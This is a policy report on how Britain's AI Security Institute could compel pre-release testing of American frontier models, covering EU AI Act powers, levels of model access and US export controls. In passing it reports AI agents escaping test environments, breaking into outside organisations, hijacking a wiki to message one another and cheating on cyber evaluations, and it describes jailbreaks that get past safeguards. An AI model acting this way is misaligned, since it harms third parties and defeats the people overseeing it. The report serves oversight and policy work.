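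To help the scheme hold together, it could require countries to write the import ban into their own law before they can be certified. Enforcement would then be automatic, and a government would have to make a political effort to stop it. The researchers admit that software is harder to control at a border than physical products, and that the system could collapse if one or two large markets left.

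The United States would not currently qualify, because its testing framework is voluntary and certification requires binding rules. If Britain alone refused AI from uncertified countries, it would lose nearly all the frontier models it uses, while American developers would lose a few per cent of their sales. A joint ban by Britain, the EU, Japan, Canada and South Korea would be a serious threat to those developers, but all five also depend on American models. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of countries could begin and admit others later. For Britain, such a group would be most useful if its members agreed to accept a single test, since a developer would then face one 30-day wait instead of five.

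## What has the EU's power to evaluate American models achieved?

A European Union law already lets regulators order American companies to open their models to testers. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to enforce that law since 2 August 2026. By 6 December it had used its powers to get answers to written questions, but there was no public sign that it had tested a model.

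### How the AI Act reaches a developer in California

The EU's AI Act covers any "provider" (roughly, a developer) that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Future of Life Institute, *Article 2*). A provider from outside the EU must first appoint a representative inside it (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*). The representative keeps the technical documentation, answers the AI Office's requests and must end the arrangement if the developer breaks the Act. Britain's medical device rules work in much the same way.

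The Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable models, which it says pose "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass that threshold. The developer must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The AI Office's own testers get access only if they demand it, and developers don't have to wait for clearance before launching.

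The AI Office would normally begin with documents, which the European Commission can request under Article 91. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer has complied, Article 92 allows the office to evaluate the model itself. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. In either case, it must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. The Commission may then request access through an API "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

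The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, spells out those means, which are very broad. The Commission can demand the model's weights, access to the servers that host it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer must remove technical limits that would materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of what the testers do. British drafters would also have to spell out such actions, and could use the regulation as a template.

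Article 93 allows the Commission to make a developer reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about it. The Commission can also restrict sales of a model or order the developer to withdraw it. In urgent cases, the July regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is prima facie evidence of a breach.

Under Article 101, the EU can fine a developer that refuses to give access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $50 billion of revenue, the limit would be $1.5 billion. Ofcom can already fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover under the Online Safety Act, so matching the EU would not require unusually large penalties by British standards.

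### Four months of questions

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Mätzler wrote that supervision had been very cooperative until then, and that the office now expected companies to have their documents ready and a representative in place.

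In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had asked developers how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one and then risks a fine.

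By mid-October, the AI Office had also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's escapes, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The escapes included the attack on Hugging Face and a case in which an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient. It could then demand more under threat of a fine, while AISI could only have asked again. The replies are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the demand produced better answers.

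On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. These could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. That seems to rule out an Article 92 evaluation of either company's models by then.

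The duty to report incidents has produced at least one filing. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to each other. OpenAI reported this to the Commission, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay", but the Commission would not disclose when it received the report. If the report came months late, the duty gave people little warning.

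Four months is too short to call the evaluation power a failure, but the procedure looks badly suited to testing models before launch. The AI Office was still reading replies weeks after it wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic, and it might then have to consult the board, request access and select experts. A developer could release a new model in the meantime. A planned launch would trigger the British access clause proposed earlier, so AISI would not need to suspect anything first.

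### Does the Act cover accidents during testing?

Some lawyers argue that the escapes are outside the Act because they happened during research. One exclusion in Article 2 covers models that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". This probably doesn't help OpenAI or Anthropic much, since both build models to sell. They have a stronger argument under another exclusion, which covers "any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research or prototyping before release.

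The Commission could argue that the testing exclusion does not cover an agent that breaks into a real company, because the exclusion does not apply to "testing in real world conditions". But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental break-in fits that definition poorly.

The Commission might have a stronger case if it started with the models these companies already sell. Their developers must assess and reduce systemic risk, and the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, says they should do so throughout a model's life, including development before release. On this view, an escape is evidence that the company assessed its risks badly. Bloomberg's sources described the possible breach in similar terms. The argument would be weaker if the company never released the model that escaped, because a voluntary code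 can't extend the law's scope.

The same dispute affects evaluations before release. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, wrote that the Commission could evaluate models before release, but Article 92 doesn't mention unreleased models. The July regulation partly supports Stan's reading because it lets the Commission prevent a model from reaching the market. A developer could reply that the regulation only implements the Act and cannot override its exclusions, and no court has decided the point.

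A separate question is whether the Act covers a finished model that a company keeps for its own use, for example to write code or help train its successor. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal analysis from the safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that it plausibly does, unless the model is used only for scientific research. Testing before internal use begins would arguably remain outside the Act. Pistillo considered the whole question open, and contrasted the Act with a Californian law that expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use.

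Britain could avoid much of this argument by following California's drafting and stating that a duty to notify covers internal models and escapes from test environments.

### What American developers and Washington accepted

Most large American developers signed the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed all three of its chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

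Refusing to sign the code doesn't exempt a company from the Act. Meta would have to show in some other way that it complied, and the Commission warned that companies that hadn't signed might receive more requests for information.

xAI's choice is informative because the company had little obvious reason to please Brussels. It accepted the chapter on evaluations and risk and rejected the one on copyright. For some developers, at least, safety testing was apparently not the hardest part of European regulation to accept. But signing a code in 2025 was cheap compared with opening a model's weights to officials, and no developer has publicly faced that demand under Article 92.

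The Trump administration opposed the code while experts were still drafting it. The US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission in spring 2025 to object, according to Bloomberg. That August, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered discriminatory, though his threat was not specifically about the AI Act.

The EU has since postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027. European companies had also lobbied for a delay, so American pressure may not have been decisive. The Commission still began enforcing the rules on general-purpose models on time, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Formally investigating two leading American companies would test its resolve more.

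### What Britain could copy

Britain could copy nearly all of the legal text, since the EU's rules on foreign providers, representatives and access would need little change to work in a British Act. The July regulation also sensibly requires the Commission, before it appoints an outside tester, to consider any contracts the tester has had with the developer over at least the previous 12 months. AISI would want a similar rule for its contractors, because relatively few organisations can test frontier models and many of them also work for developers.

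The EU market is much larger than Britain's, with about 450 million people and an economy roughly five times the size, so a developer might accept a difficult evaluation to keep its European customers but not its British ones, particularly if AISI asked for weights or employee-level access. The Commission also negotiates trade for all 27 member states, which makes it hard for the US government to single out one of them, while Britain would face any retaliation alone. It would therefore be prudent for Britain to ask for less than the EU can demand, and on the same terms from every developer.

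Britain would also need an institution with legal powers. The AI Office has a statutory role, procedures for protecting trade secrets and a court to hear appeals, while AISI has none of these. Parliament could give AISI the powers directly or let a regulator use AISI's testers. The second option would keep AISI's research somewhat separate from decisions about fines, and might help AISI stay on good terms with developers.

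AISI has an advantage over the EU's AI Office in technical staff. The AI Office employed more than 140 people in 2026, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds. AISI has over a hundred technical experts and has been testing unreleased models for years. The staff figures aren't quite comparable, but Britain clearly has more practical experience than the EU. The EU recruited its lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, from Oxford. If both had the same legal power, AISI could probably use it sooner.

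### Could Britain use the evidence developers prepare for the EU?

Developers that signed the code's safety chapter prepare a "Model Report" for the AI Office on each new model with systemic risk. In it, they set out their evaluations and explain why they consider the remaining risks acceptable. Pistillo notes that they must also describe how the model has been used, including in developing or overseeing other models, and outline plans for developing it further over the next six months. AISI would learn things from such a report that it couldn't discover by testing the model through an API.

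AISI can't get a copy just by asking the Commission, because the Act protects confidential information. The Act lets the Commission share such information with foreign regulators under a confidentiality arrangement, but AISI is not a regulator, so it might need a new legal status as well as an agreement.

Parliament could avoid this difficulty by requiring any developer that supplies a frontier model in Britain to send AISI whatever it sends the AI Office about that model's risks. The developer would already have done the work, so it could hardly complain about the cost. British courts are also used to demands for existing documents, including those held abroad.

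But the copies might arrive too late. Under the code, the report is generally due by the EU launch, but a developer acting in good faith may send the full version up to 15 business days later. Developers have also delayed models in the EU more often than in Britain, so a model could reach British users before its European report exists. A British Act could deal with this by setting its own deadline and accepting reports in the EU format. It should also require an equivalent report from companies that haven't signed the code or don't sell in the EU.

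A developer's report would still be the developer's account of its own model. AISI could use it to decide which tests to run and to check whether the company had missed a danger, but it would need access to the model to run those tests or make that check. EU paperwork could therefore satisfy most of a British duty to notify and much of a duty to hand over test results, but it could not replace a duty to give access. The AI Office has not yet published any evaluations of its own that Britain could use instead.

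## How would Britain test a model held on American servers?

Giving AISI "access" to a model could mean anything from an ordinary customer account to a copy of the model. If a British law didn't specify which, developers would choose, and most would expose as little as possible. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three broad kinds. With black-box access, testers send the model requests and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal calculations or the ability to train it further, and white-box access gives testers full access to the model. Most outside evaluators currently get black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

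### What can AISI learn by buying the product?

AISI can test the public version of a closed model without special help, because it can open an account like any other customer. If its testers get the model to break into a simulated network, they know that it can do at least that much. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes such results as a lower bound on capability. They learn much less from a failed attempt, because the model may have been able to do the task but refused.

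Public models often refuse requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said in its safety overview that it had also trained Astra to refuse more requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. A tester who asked for help with hacking hundreds of times a day would presumably be flagged.

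AISI can use jailbreaks to get round a model's safeguards. Its *Updates on AISI's work* lists an automated technique, published in February 2026, for producing jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. But a jailbreak takes time to find, and the developer can block it after noticing it.

Britain can't buy access to some models. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only, and for the first time left AISI out of pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that only selected American organisations could use it. Claude Fable 5.1 is generally available and shares Mythos's underlying model, but it blocks some cyber security and biology work that Mythos allows. A tester with a Fable account could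 therefore study those blocks without learning what the model can do without them.

Timing is a bigger problem, because by the time the AI Security Institute (AISI) can buy access to a model, criminals can too, and the developer has lost the chance to fix it before launch. Customers also can't test models that developers use only internally, yet AISI warned in October that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

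### What needs the developer's help?

Outsiders can use an unreleased closed model only if the company gives them access. The simplest arrangement is a pre-release API account, which lets testers look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards while the developer can still change both. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a jailbreak that government testers built to hide harmful exchanges from the company's detection system. Anthropic redesigned the system's architecture instead of just patching the flaw.

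Testers learn more from a version with the safeguards removed, often called a "helpful-only" model because its developer hasn't trained it to refuse. If that version fails to plan an attack, testers can rule out refusal as the reason. Developers have given AISI this access voluntarily. Anthropic provided a range of versions, from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded. Between May and August 2025, OpenAI gave AISI models without guardrails, prototypes of its safeguards and access to its internal monitoring models, according to CyberScoop. Without a developer's help, AISI could at best jailbreak the public product.

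Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers often show customers only a summary of it, or nothing. The full reasoning helps testers tell whether a model failed, refused or recognised that it was in a test. AISI can record everything its own test agents do, and it needs those records because it found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations in July 2026. It can't see the developer's logs of internal use, or the scores that safety filters give each request, unless the developer shares them. Anthropic gave testers those scores, so they could see how close an attack had come to working.

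Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. Charnock and colleagues argue that it gives a more reliable upper estimate of what a model can do, because it can bring out abilities that prompts miss. Some developers sell fine-tuning for certain models, so AISI could buy it for those, but not for an unreleased model.

Grey-box access can also include the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word, which help testers assess rare behaviour. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. With the probabilities, the tester can estimate directly how likely that answer is.

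Access to a model's weights allows the deepest tests. Researchers can examine and alter the model's internal state while it runs, which sometimes reveals dangerous abilities that no prompt had brought out. AISI can't lawfully obtain a closed model's weights without the developer's cooperation, but the developer needn't hand over a copy. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes "de facto white-box" access, in which testers run whatever processes they like on the model but can't copy its weights.

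### How could a developer comply and still weaken the test?

A developer could obey a loosely written access law and still leave AISI with a nearly useless test, for instance by opening the account only a few days before launch. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though Anthropic was cooperating voluntarily. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that with three weeks or less, testers usually can't design new methods or repeat tests that went wrong.

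A limit on how many requests AISI may send would do similar damage. If a model breaks into a simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the range narrows to 21–40%. AISI has also shown that models achieve more when testers allow them more computing power per attempt, so a tight limit can make a model look safer than it is.

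AISI examined a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. Developers commonly keep working on a model while outsiders test it, so the results may not apply to the version that goes on sale. This is more likely with a 20-day test than with a five-day one.

Testers also lose time, though less visibly, when they lack a company's internal documents. Anthropic gave government testers its safeguard designs, known weaknesses and detailed content rules so that they could concentrate on the most likely problems instead of "searching blindly". Without this information, AISI might spend a week finding a flaw the company already knew about.

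Parliament can forbid most of this, but it can't make developers cooperate willingly. At critical stages, Anthropic's engineers were in daily contact with the testers, whereas a developer that resented the law could wait until the deadline to answer each question. Compulsion would therefore help most with developers that refuse access altogether, and it could make tests worse if it soured relations with those already helping.

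### What would the duty have to specify?

The access clause proposed earlier requires 30 days' access, which contains 20 to 22 weekdays. That roughly matches the European period, but public holidays or a faulty login could shorten it. Regulations could define the duty more exactly:

> (1) A developer must give the Institute:
>
> (a) the version it intends to release, the same version without safeguards, and details of any later changes to either;
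>
> (b) the level of access the Institute selects from a published list, based on how far the model's capabilities exceed those of earlier models;
>
> (c) ten working days' notice, then at least 20 working days of functioning access before release;
>
> (d) the listed documents, enough computing capacity for the planned tests, and a named engineer who replies within one working day.
>
> (2) The Institute must:
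>
> (a) meet published security standards, monitor its tests and stop any that go beyond the agreed limits;
>
> (b) restrict confidential information to named staff and use it only for assessing safety.

Paragraph (1)(b) follows Charnock and colleagues, who suggest black-box access for minor updates, grey-box access for significant jumps in capability and white-box access for the largest jumps. Otherwise developers would face the most intrusive test for every small revision.

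AISI has these duties because the developers' security concerns are reasonable. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) identifies seven kinds of risk from outside access, including model theft, stolen login details and access that continues after the test is over. The research, which Google supported, covers private evaluators rather than government ones, but access by AISI would create most of the same risks.

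In August 2026 AISI reported an accident of its own, in which agents in one of its cyber tests used their internet access to act against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened internet controls, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed their design, and could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's safeguards were also off when its agents attacked Hugging Face, and the company believes its normal ones would have prevented the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Testers most need the versions without safeguards, which are also the most dangerous to run.

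Confidentiality needs particular care because AISI recruits from the companies it tests. Its senior staff include people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and some will presumably go back. One solution, proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing*, is a clean team, whose members can see confidential information but take no part in competitive decisions. AISI would then have to restrict what testers could do for a rival developer after leaving.

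### Where could the test run?

| Location | What the US company must do | What the US government must do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely, on the developer's servers | Open accounts, provide computing power and support | Nothing, unless it restricts the access | Testers can't confirm which version they are using |
| A secure facility in Britain | Send a protected copy of the weights and help to run it | Possibly approve an export | Cost, and the risk of theft |
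| The developer's US site, with British staff | Provide rooms, equipment and supervision | Admit the staff, and consent to any compulsory inspection | The company controls the building and the machines |

Remote testing is the obvious default. The weights stay in America, and testers in London can still do some grey-box and white-box work through a suitably designed API. But the developer could watch the tests and prepare the model for them, so the law should forbid developers to train on AISI's questions. AISI could also save some of the model's answers, then repeat the questions after launch and compare the results to check that the released version is the one it tested.

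A British facility would give AISI the most independence, since the developer could not see the tests or cut them off. But the developer would have to send its model, its most valuable asset, abroad, and Britain would need enough advanced chips and specialist staff to run it. A developer that already served customers from a British data centre would have less reason to object, though it might not put a new model there until launch.

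Testing at the developer's site suits work on the model's weights, because the weights never leave the company's control. AISI announced a San Francisco office in 2024, so some of its staff may already be nearby. They could visit under a voluntary agreement, but to inspect the site using British legal powers they would need the US government's consent as well as the company's.

Remote access would be enough for most tests, and British testers would visit the developer for the few models that justified white-box work. A British facility would be hard to justify just to avoid inconvenience, but easier to justify if access to the American servers became unreliable.

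### A test from notice to report

Suppose a San Francisco company plans to launch a closed model in Britain in six weeks' time. The model runs only in Virginia.

In the first week, the company notifies AISI and sends its own test results. These show a large jump in hacking ability, so AISI assigns eight people and asks for grey-box access, including fine-tuning, the model's full reasoning and a version without safeguards. In the second week, the company opens accounts for the team, and both sides agree who can stop a test and how to reach them at night. AISI sends the model harmless requests to check that everything works, and then the 20 working days begin.

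In week three, AISI gives the unprotected version 40 hacking tasks and runs each one 50 times, for 2,000 runs in all. The company allows 500 runs a day, so this takes four days. With a limit of 100 a day, the runs would have taken 20 days and used up the whole testing period. The model gets through the hardest simulated network in 12 of its 50 attempts.

The testers spend week four reading the records. In two of the successful attempts, the model had found an answer file left on the machine, so the testers discard and repeat those attempts. They then triple the computing power for each attempt, and the model succeeds 20 times out of 50. A short round of fine-tuning raises the success rate only slightly.

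In week five they move to the version that customers will use. After 30 hours of work, one tester finds a jailbreak that gets it to carry out the same attack. AISI tells the company that afternoon, and the company changes its filters. In week six the jailbreak no longer works. The company then supplies the final version, and AISI repeats 200 of the original runs to check that this version behaves like the one tested earlier.

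AISI sends its report to the company and the minister on the Friday. AISI can report that the model can break into a network of this kind, how often it succeeded, and how long the safeguards held against a skilled tester. It can't rule out other jailbreaks, or dangerous abilities outside the tasks it chose. A duty to give access would not stop the company from launching on Monday, whatever the report contains.

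AISI seems to have enough staff to put eight people on each test. Three tests at a time would occupy 24 of its more than 100 technical staff. But AISI assessed 30 models in the two years to 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues, so it would have to more than double its pace to run the 36 tests a year estimated earlier.

The test depends on the company at every stage. If the company refused to open the accounts in week two, British officials could start enforcement against its British business, but they couldn't run any tasks. The American government could also stop the testing by intervening. The 17-day stoppage that began in late September ended in October, when Washington reversed its request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Another stoppage of that length would take up more than half of the testing period.

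### Open-weight models

Once the developer of an open-weight model has published the files, AISI can do nearly all of this by itself, without permission from the company or its government. It can run the model on British machines for as long as it likes, remove the safeguards, fine-tune it and examine the weights. The developer can't impose a rate limit or switch to another version. AISI may still lack documents about how the developer trained the model.

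Everyone else can do the same, and the copies cannot be recalled if testing finds a problem. Safeguards built into the weights may not last. In October 2026 AISI reported on open models used in biology whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked, but its effect did not necessarily last after fine-tuning. Tests before the weights are published should therefore include fine-tuning, because users will be able to do it. Until publication, AISI needs the developer's help, as it does with a closed model.

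Testing open models after publication can still help hospitals and banks prepare their defences, and testing closed models can warn them earlier. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had similar cyber abilities to closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. If AISI finds a new hacking ability in a closed American model, British organisations may have only a few months before anyone can download a model with the same ability.

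## Can the US government stop American developers from giving Britain access?

The US government cut off British access to new American models at least once in 2026, and apparently twice. In June the Commerce Department issued a binding order that stopped all foreign use of two Anthropic models. In September it emerged that the White House had asked developers to keep new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them, and Anthropic seems to have agreed. The US government's legal power over remote testing is weaker than these cases suggest, so a British legal duty to allow testing could make a difference when American officials only make a request, though it would do little against a binding order.

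### The June order

Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, had been on sale for three days when the order arrived, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British think tank RUSI. AISI and the US government had both helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21pm on Friday 12 June. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reported a 90-minute deadline. Anthropic couldn't sort its customers by nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

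The two sides gave different reasons. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern, but that officials seemed worried about a jailbreak of Fable 5. The company had watched a demonstration, which turned up a few minor, already known software flaws that rival models could also find. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak made a working cyber weapon possible and that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, set out both accounts and thought the facts were still unclear.

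Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the order before Congress in July. He said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments, according to S&P Global (2026).

Commerce lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June it allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic described these partners as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, so AISI was presumably not among them. In a second letter, dated 30 June, Commerce removed the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide by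 1 July.

In return, Anthropic committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for these models, but the 26 June letter recording the commitment did not explain what that meant, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

### The requests that followed

OpenAI was under no export order, but on 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier.

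In July, the broadcaster CNBC reported that the White House was now deciding which organisations could use the companies' restricted models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) noted that CNBC relied on two unnamed sources and that the White House called the arrangement voluntary.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without AISI's usual tests, and said it was working with the US government to extend access beyond the first American partners. The British press noticed AISI's exclusion on 9 September, before anyone had reported a White House request. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) presented the exclusion as Anthropic bypassing the institute.

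Politico supplied the likely explanation on 24 September, when it reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). These sources were all anonymous, and neither the White House nor the two companies commented. However, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

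The American official gave two reasons. The government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, and it was entitled to go first "because they're American companies". The official added that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". But AISI had tested Fable 5 in the weeks before its June launch, which seems to conflict with that claim. Either the policy was newer than the official implied, or it had previously allowed both governments to test at once.

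It is less clear how many models AISI missed. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) counted the Opus 5.5 launch as Anthropic's second refusal in a month, but neither company confirmed it.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. Reuters asked Trump's representatives and both companies for comment and got no immediate reply, according to The Straits Times. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the reversal "a big win for the UK". The usual figure of 17 days is the time between the two newspaper reports. If the request also explains the exclusion from Mythos 5.1, AISI went without normal access for at least 40 days.

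AISI has since had early access to at least one important model. Its December 2026 study *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* includes tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic announced in November.

But the administration has still not published the rules behind that access, a voluntary framework for new models that it finished in August. Two days after the reported reversal, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know whether the framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments. AISI may therefore be relying on a permission that American officials could withdraw as informally as they gave it.

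### What can Washington legally forbid?

Export controls are the US government's strongest tool. They cover software and technical information as well as physical goods. The Commerce Department runs the main system under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. If Commerce requires a licence for an item, wilfully sending it abroad without one is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

Commerce normally starts by classifying the item, using a published list of technical descriptions, each with a code. Exporters check whether their product fits one. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of some advanced models to this list, but the Trump administration abandoned the rule that May. The list therefore had no entry for frontier models when Commerce wrote to Anthropic.

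The June order used a faster route, an "is informed" letter, in which Commerce privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. The letter takes effect at once, with no public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explained that Commerce had regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but never to keep a product from every foreigner. Kessler told Congress that a letter doesn't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

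American law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. British testers therefore couldn't avoid an export order by working in the developer's building in California. An order as broad as June's would also shut out British staff at OpenAI's and Anthropic's London offices.

An order's chances in court depend on what the developer shares with AISI. Model weights are the easiest case for the government, because whoever has them can run the model. Rozenshtein called them the "cleanest fit" for export controls. Internal documents might also qualify, since the regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use an item. But the government would have to identify the controlled item that the documents help someone make or use, and Mayer Brown pointed out that the June letter didn't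 identify one.

The US government has a weaker case for blocking remote access, which AISI uses for most of its tests. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce said that using software over the internet is not an export if the software stays where it is. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

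Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also relied on the wording of the rules, under which an export to a foreigner inside the country requires a "release" of technology. Somebody who types a question and reads the answer never sees the weights or the code. Commerce might reply that a user can train a copycat model on the answers to millions of questions, which is called distillation. But the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country already exclude finished software in the form that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably shouldn't make a chat session a controlled release.

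Another theory is that a model's answers can themselves be controlled technology. Rozenshtein thought this could be argued for answers that help someone build cyberattack tools. The theory would affect AISI more than an ordinary customer, because AISI's testers spend weeks trying to get such answers, which customers seldom want.

The June letter also relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Britain is an ally and isn't one of those countries, so Commerce would struggle to use the rule against AISI alone. It would probably rely instead on its power to put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. No court seems to have decided whether that power covers access to a model. An American company with employees in Canada sued over the order on 23 June, but Commerce dropped the restrictions a week later.

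An order can be just as effective when its legal basis is doubtful. Anthropic disagreed with the June letter but obeyed it the same evening. Even if a developer sued and won, the 30 days set aside for a British test would probably be over by then.

"Classification" can also mean secrecy. The US government can classify information that it produces or controls, which could include CAISI's test results. It can't generally make a private company's model secret just because officials find it alarming. A developer that received classified findings from CAISI could not pass them to AISI without permission, but it could still let AISI run its own tests.

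| American tool | What it covers | Does it bind the developer? | Likely effect on AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding weights to the control list | Copies of the weights, and foreigners' access to them | Yes | No copy in Britain without a licence, and limits on work at the developer's site |
| "Is informed" letter | Whatever models and users the letter names | Yes, immediately, unless a court overturns it | Could stop all testing, with the weakest legal basis for remote use |
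| Secrecy classification | Information the government produces or controls | Yes, for people who hold it | AISI might not see American results |
| Informal request | Anything officials choose to ask for | No | Depends on whether the company agrees |

A developer that declines a request breaks no law, but it has to guess how officials will respond. Kessler gave a strong hint when asked how the government could get the next company to come forward. He said companies now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Anthropic had further reason to be careful because it was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a "supply chain risk".

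### If London orders access and Washington forbids it

If Parliament had already passed the 30-day access clause proposed earlier, developers could have obeyed both British and American law during most of the events of 2026.

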